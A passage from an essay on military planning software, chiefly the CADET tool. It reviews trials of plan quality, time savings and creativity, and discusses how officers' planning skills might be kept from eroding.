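Schmitt and Klein thought software could help with execution planning and paperwork but was unsuited to generating COAs, which needed a "spark of creativity". Their claim about software's abilities has not held up, since the tools in the Air Force trials generated whole COAs in under a minute. But it is still worth considering as advice on which work people should keep, and CADET shows how planners could follow it.

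| Arrangement | Who invents the plans | Who works out the detail | What the commander practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process by hand | Staff | Staff | Comparing plans |
| Software shows several plans | Software | Software | Comparing plans |
| Schmitt and Klein's method | Commander | Staff | Inventing and improving a plan |
| CADET | Commander or staff | Software | Inventing or correcting plans |

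The commander does much the same job in the first two rows. Replacing the staff's three plans with three from the software mainly takes practice away from the staff, some of whom will later become commanders. An army that checked only its current commanders for deskilling could miss most of it.

CADET leaves the staff to make the sketch and some difficult corrections. When it finds a conflict, such as a unit that can't arrive in time, it completes the plan anyway and highlights the problem. Kott and colleagues found that users often solved such problems with knowledge the software lacked, or decided that the risk was worth taking. Users could watch the plan develop about ten tasks at a time, but typically did so only a few times before they trusted the software enough to let it run to the end. Following the software's reasoning this way doesn't give users much practice if they stop doing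 it so soon.

#### Were the plans any good?

Kott and colleagues had nine judges, nearly all serving or recently retired senior officers, assess the quality of CADET's plans. The plans covered five brigade attacks from past US Army exercises. For each attack, a judge could receive either the human staff's original plan or one that CADET had produced and a retired officer had lightly edited. The researchers also made disguised copies, adding spelling mistakes to some machine plans and tidying up some human plans, so that judges wouldn't mark a plan down for looking computer-made.

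CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4, on a scale where 5 meant typical Army quality. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test was too small to show that the two were equal. Each judge graded four plans, which gave about 18 grades for each kind. With a standard deviation of about 2, the true difference could have been anywhere from 1.5 points in favor of the human plans to about one point in favor of CADET's.

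The time saving was much clearer. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, including editing but not entering the sketch. Nobody had recorded how long the human plans took, so Kott and colleagues used an estimate of about 16 person-hours from people familiar with similar exercises.

#### Did the software encourage planning by the book?

The Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory tested CADET as part of a larger set of tools at Fort Leavenworth. The lab was concerned, among other things, that software might make officers plan by the book and become more predictable to the enemy. Kott and colleagues' later account describes two teams of eight officers each, but the original report, *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002), describes eight officers in two groups of four. The original is probably right, because it explains how the researchers trained the eight together and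 then split them up.

The officers were majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service. After four hours of training, one group planned a brigade operation with the software and the other planned it by hand. The next day, the groups switched methods and worked on a similar scenario. Each time, both groups had to sketch three courses of action and develop the best one in detail, so even with the software, the officers devised all the plans themselves.

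The two methods produced plans with similar expected losses and times to complete the mission. The software could have cut several hours from the analysis. Rasch and colleagues found no evidence that the software led to less imaginative plans. They explain that the officers drew their own sketches and the software didn't restrict what they could draw.

This result is reassuring about CADET's division of labour but has little bearing on software that invents the plans. The report also doesn't measure imagination, and it warns that there were too few rounds for statistically valid results. It suggests that fast software could make staffs more creative by letting them try unusual ideas with little effort, which is plausible but wasn't tested.

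The officers changed only 10 to 15% of the entries in the software's detailed schedule, and Rasch and colleagues took this to mean that they agreed with the rest. But the officers had trouble understanding the schedule, even though it used a standard Army format, so they may have left some entries alone because they couldn't tell whether those entries were wrong. The researchers suspect that such a table is good for recording one's own thinking but doesn't explain someone else's well.

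CADET could also weaken the skill it is supposed to protect. Schmitt and Klein say that planners can't think of a reasonable plan without some idea of how people would carry it out. Officers presumably learn how plans are carried out partly by doing the tedious work that CADET takes over, such as calculating how long a fuel convoy takes to reach the river. A major who has never done such calculations may sketch bold plans that the software keeps marking as impossible. The major might learn the same lesson from the software's fast feedback, or might keep moving arrows until the warnings disappear without learning why the plans were impossible.

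### Practising without the list

Vallor suggests limiting automation to decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, and using AI elsewhere to give soldiers better information or feedback on their own choices. Planning software could give such feedback by identifying weaknesses in a staff's plan before generating its own. She doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to build virtue, but this matters less for practical skills such as timing a river crossing, which armies already teach through exercises.

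Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends including compulsory reflection periods in planning exercises with AI, to reduce automation bias and strengthen independent judgement. Reflection would help officers judge plans, but they would still need practice inventing them. A staff could plan some exercises entirely by hand and look at the software's plans only afterwards. Any plan that nobody had thought of would then be a useful lesson.

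An army could also measure planning skill directly by having each staff plan one exercise a year without the software. Judges would grade the plans without knowing which year each came from. Staffs that hadn't yet received the software would be tested the same way, so that the army could separate the software's effect from changes in training or personnel.
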